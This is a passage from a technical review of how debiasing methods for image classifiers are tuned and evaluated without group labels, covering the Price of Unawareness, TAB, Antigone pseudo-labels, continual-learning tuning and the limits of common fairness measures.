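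Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the field should focus on methods that don't use bias labels. However, they tuned every method on validation accuracy averaged over groups, so LfF and spectral decoupling also benefited from bias labels. LfF needed this help on CelebA, where its published setting of *q* = 0.7 reached 86% on blond men but did poorly on the other groups, and the researchers had to lower *q* to 0.1.

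To test how much the tuning data matter, they chose among nine versions of each method using

Acc(α) = Σ<sub>g</sub> *p*<sub>g</sub><sup>α</sup> Acc<sub>g</sub> / Σ<sub>g</sub> *p*<sub>g</sub><sup>α</sup>

where *p*<sub>g</sub> is the share of group *g* and Acc<sub>g</sub> the accuracy on it. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary average accuracy, and setting it to 0 weights all groups equally. For the two networks above, α = 1 favours network A by 94.6% to 93.3%, and α = 0 favours network B by 87% to 64%. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most with α for upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, three of the four methods that had improved on standard training. It varied least for LNL and IRM, which had not improved on it.

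### The price of not knowing the groups

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure the cost of tuning without group labels with a ratio that they call the Price of Unawareness:

PoU = max<sub>γ</sub> WGA(γ) / WGA(γ<sub>acc</sub>)

WGA(γ) is the worst-group test accuracy with settings γ, and γ<sub>acc</sub> are the settings with the highest average validation accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that choosing settings by average accuracy loses no worst-group accuracy. The numerator uses the best result on the test set, so the ratio is an upper limit on the gain from having group labels in a validation set.

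The next table shows worst-group accuracy for the settings selected by average accuracy, and the mean worst-group accuracy over all settings tried. The CelebA experiments used 15% of the usual training set.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen | Waterbirds, mean | Waterbirds, PoU | CelebA, chosen | CelebA, mean | CelebA, PoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 44.9% | 27.2% | 1.03 | 34.8% | 24.5% | 1.01 |
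| LfF | 51.1% | 51.7% | 1.32 | 40.0% | 45.6% | 1.68 |
| JTT | 44.5% | 49.6% | 1.36 | 37.8% | 41.1% | 1.25 |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 1.53 | 37.0% | 29.9% | 1.07 |
| TAB | 55.9% | 55.9% | 1.00 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 1.00 |

JTT could have reached about 60% on Waterbirds, but tuning it by average accuracy gave a version that was no better than standard training. In five of the six results for LfF, JTT and MaskTune, picking a setting at random would have been better on average than picking the one with the highest validation accuracy. Using group labels in training did not remove the problem, as Group DRO reached only 68.5% on Waterbirds when tuned by average accuracy.

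TAB, the method that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, avoids the choice by having no settings of its own. It

1. trains a helper network in the standard way and records the loss of every training image in every pass;
2. splits the images of each class into two clusters according to these loss histories;
3. copies random images from the smaller cluster until both are the same size;
4. trains a new network from the start on the enlarged dataset.

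JTT depends on stopping its first network at the right moment, but a loss history still shows which images were hard to learn even if training continues too long. If the clusters matched the backgrounds exactly, TAB would add 450 copies of cows on sand and 450 of camels on grass. On Waterbirds, copying raised the share of bias-conflicting images from 5% to 66%, although the smaller clusters contained only 41% of the original bias-conflicting images. On CelebA, the share rose from 0.8% to 9.4%, which may explain the smaller gain there.

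TAB's Price of Unawareness is 1 by definition, because there is only one version to choose, but LfF's best setting would have reached about 67% on both datasets, well above TAB. TAB also takes its learning rate and weight decay from the tuned standard network, and always using two clusters assumes something about the bias. A streaming learner sees each image only once, so it would have one loss value per image and no loss history for TAB to cluster.

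### Making group labels from mistakes

Another option is to create approximate group labels for the validation set. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Antigone, which trains standard networks with many settings and stopping points. Each network splits the validation images into those it classifies correctly and those it doesn't. As in JTT, the misclassified images stand in for the disadvantaged group.

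To choose among these divisions, Antigone computes the average image of each network's correct set and incorrect set, and picks the network whose two averages are furthest apart. Combining the resulting pseudo-labels with the class labels gives four groups that can be used to tune another method such as JTT.

Some of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but they can still rank networks correctly. Let α now be the share of the correct set that really belongs to the disadvantaged group, and β the share of the incorrect set that belongs to the advantaged one. Suppose the errors are random, so that each set is simply a mixture of the two groups. If a network recognises cows at rate *r*<sub>1</sub> on grass and *r*<sub>0</sub> on sand, the measured gap is

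[(1 − α)*r*<sub>1</sub> + α*r*<sub>0</sub>] − [β*r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − β)*r*<sub>0</sub>] = (1 − α − β)(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the true gap of 68 points for network A shrinks to 40.8, and the gap of 14 points for network B shrinks to 8.4, so network B still looks less biased. The distance between the average images shrinks in the same proportion, so maximising that distance minimises the noise.

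This result covers gaps between groups, including the equal opportunity gap, but not worst-group accuracy. Suppose one network recognises 100% of cows on grass and 50% on sand, and another recognises 60% and 55%. The second has higher worst-group accuracy, but with the same noise, the measured rates for the incorrect set are 65% and 56.5%, so the first appears better. Veldanda and colleagues reduce the risk of choosing the wrong network by comparing only networks with similar average accuracy.

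The assumption of random errors is also doubtful, because a network's mistakes depend on the image. Blurred or unusual cows would be grouped with the cows on sand, and tuning would then favour networks that handle blur. Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's guarantees don't apply in this case. On CelebA, JTT reached 73.9% on the worst group with pseudo-labels whose errors were random, compared with 66.7% with Antigone's pseudo-labels. Antigone also assumes, like JTT and LfF, that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature.

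In the main CelebA test, worst-group accuracy was 38.7% with standard training. JTT reached up to 68.1% when tuned with Antigone and 78.6% when tuned with true group labels. The gap was much smaller for AFR, which retrains only the last layer and gives more weight to images the first network classifies poorly. AFR scored 81% with Antigone and 82% with true labels on CelebA, and 82% and 84% on Waterbirds. Only 60% of Antigone's pseudo-labels on CelebA were correct, so some methods can be tuned well with very noisy labels. But Antigone handles only one two-valued attribute at a time, and it needs a stored validation set and many training runs.

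### Tuning on a stream

Most continual-learning studies choose settings by training on the whole sequence of tasks once for each candidate setting. A learner that sees the stream only once can't do this. Cha and Cho (2024) add in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* that many studies tune directly on the test data.

One realistic alternative is to tune on the first task and then keep the settings fixed. With ten tasks and 30 candidate settings, this takes about 40 single-task training runs instead of 300. In *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with tuning on the whole sequence and with three ways of retuning for each task. With five replay methods on standard image datasets, no approach was consistently better than the others. They suggest that researchers need benchmarks that can distinguish the approaches.

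Those experiments measured average accuracy on data without deliberate shortcuts, so they don't show that first-task tuning works for debiasing. If the first task is biased, its held-out images will probably have the same bias, and average accuracy will be higher for a network like A. If the first task is unbiased, stronger debiasing may appear only to lower accuracy, and tuning would then choose a correction too weak for later, biased tasks.

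Group labels for held-out images would help, but a streaming learner can hold out only a few. With 25 images in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 8 percentage points. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that with little data, tuning for the worst group can be so noisy that tuning for overall loss is often more reliable. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), average accuracy on the three worst groups was a better guide than accuracy on the worst group alone when there were many groups. With the largest number of groups tested, even ordinary accuracy was a slightly better guide than worst-group accuracy.

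Researchers could instead tune a method in advance on an artificial stream whose shortcuts they know. Cha and Cho tested a similar procedure for ordinary continual learning, choosing settings on one dataset and applying them to another with the same number of tasks and classes. In more than 8,000 experiments, most recent methods fell short of their reported performance, and several did worse than older ones. Settings for debiasing might transfer even less well, because the artificial shortcuts would also have to resemble the real ones.

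### What each measure can miss

Even a well-tuned network can look unbiased on the wrong measure.

| Measure | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Class labels | Complete failure on small groups |
| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels | Shortcuts nobody labelled, and false alarms |
| Bias-flipped misclassification rate | Copies of test images with only the shortcut changed | Poor accuracy, and shortcuts nobody thought to change |
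| Accuracy with backgrounds removed | Outlines of the objects | Misleading backgrounds, and shortcuts on the object itself |

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives an extreme example of the first problem. The version with the highest average accuracy, 89.9%, had a worst-group accuracy of 18.5%.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure precision, the share of images given a label that really belong to that class. Yang and colleagues found that as worst-group accuracy rises, worst-case precision tends to fall. Suppose 20 of 1,000 men are blond. A network that finds 10 of them and wrongly labels 10 dark-haired men blond has a precision of 50%. Another that finds 18 but wrongly labels 98 others blond is much more accurate on blond men, but its precision is only 16%. In medicine, that could mean false diagnoses for many healthy patients.

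The bias-flipped rate is informative only alongside accuracy. A network that classifies every animal as a cow has a perfect rate of 0%, since changing the background never changes its prediction.

DropTop's tests use images without backgrounds, so they cannot show how a network reacts to a misleading background. The benchmark behind those tests, ImageNet-9, has other weaknesses. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined a test based on ImageNet-9's backgrounds and found that standard training gave similar accuracy across groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. The test also barely distinguished between debiasing methods.

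### Natural data and pretrained models

Results on one dataset are a poor guide to others. In published results analysed by Bell and colleagues, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. They found that spurious correlations were not the main difficulty on Dollar Street, a dataset of household objects from around the world. Choosing a method by its average over all benchmarks gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.65%, and choosing the method that did best on the most similar benchmark gave 59.25%.

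Tuning may explain many of the differences between methods. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared seven fairness methods on tabular personal data with known groups. Once the researchers had tuned each method's settings, most achieved similar trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. When Yang and colleagues removed group labels from both training and validation and tuned by worst-class accuracy instead, JTT averaged 60.1% accuracy on the worst group across 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for standard training and 52.9% for LfF.

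Pretrained models still require choosing settings, but theory can sometimes supply a value. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adapts CLIP using a setting τ that controls how strongly training favours small inferred groups. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, average accuracy fell steadily as τ rose, so tuning by average accuracy would have set τ to zero and switched the correction off. Worst-group accuracy was generally best near τ = 1, the value the theory predicts for equal weighting of groups. A streaming learner could fix such a value in advance, though the correction would still depend on inferring the groups correctly.

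Large models that answer questions about any image are harder to evaluate because nobody can list all the relevant groups. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) notes that earlier benchmarks cover narrow tasks with known groups, and that most correction methods assume someone will fine-tune the model for one task. Neither condition holds when someone uses a general chatbot without fine-tuning it.
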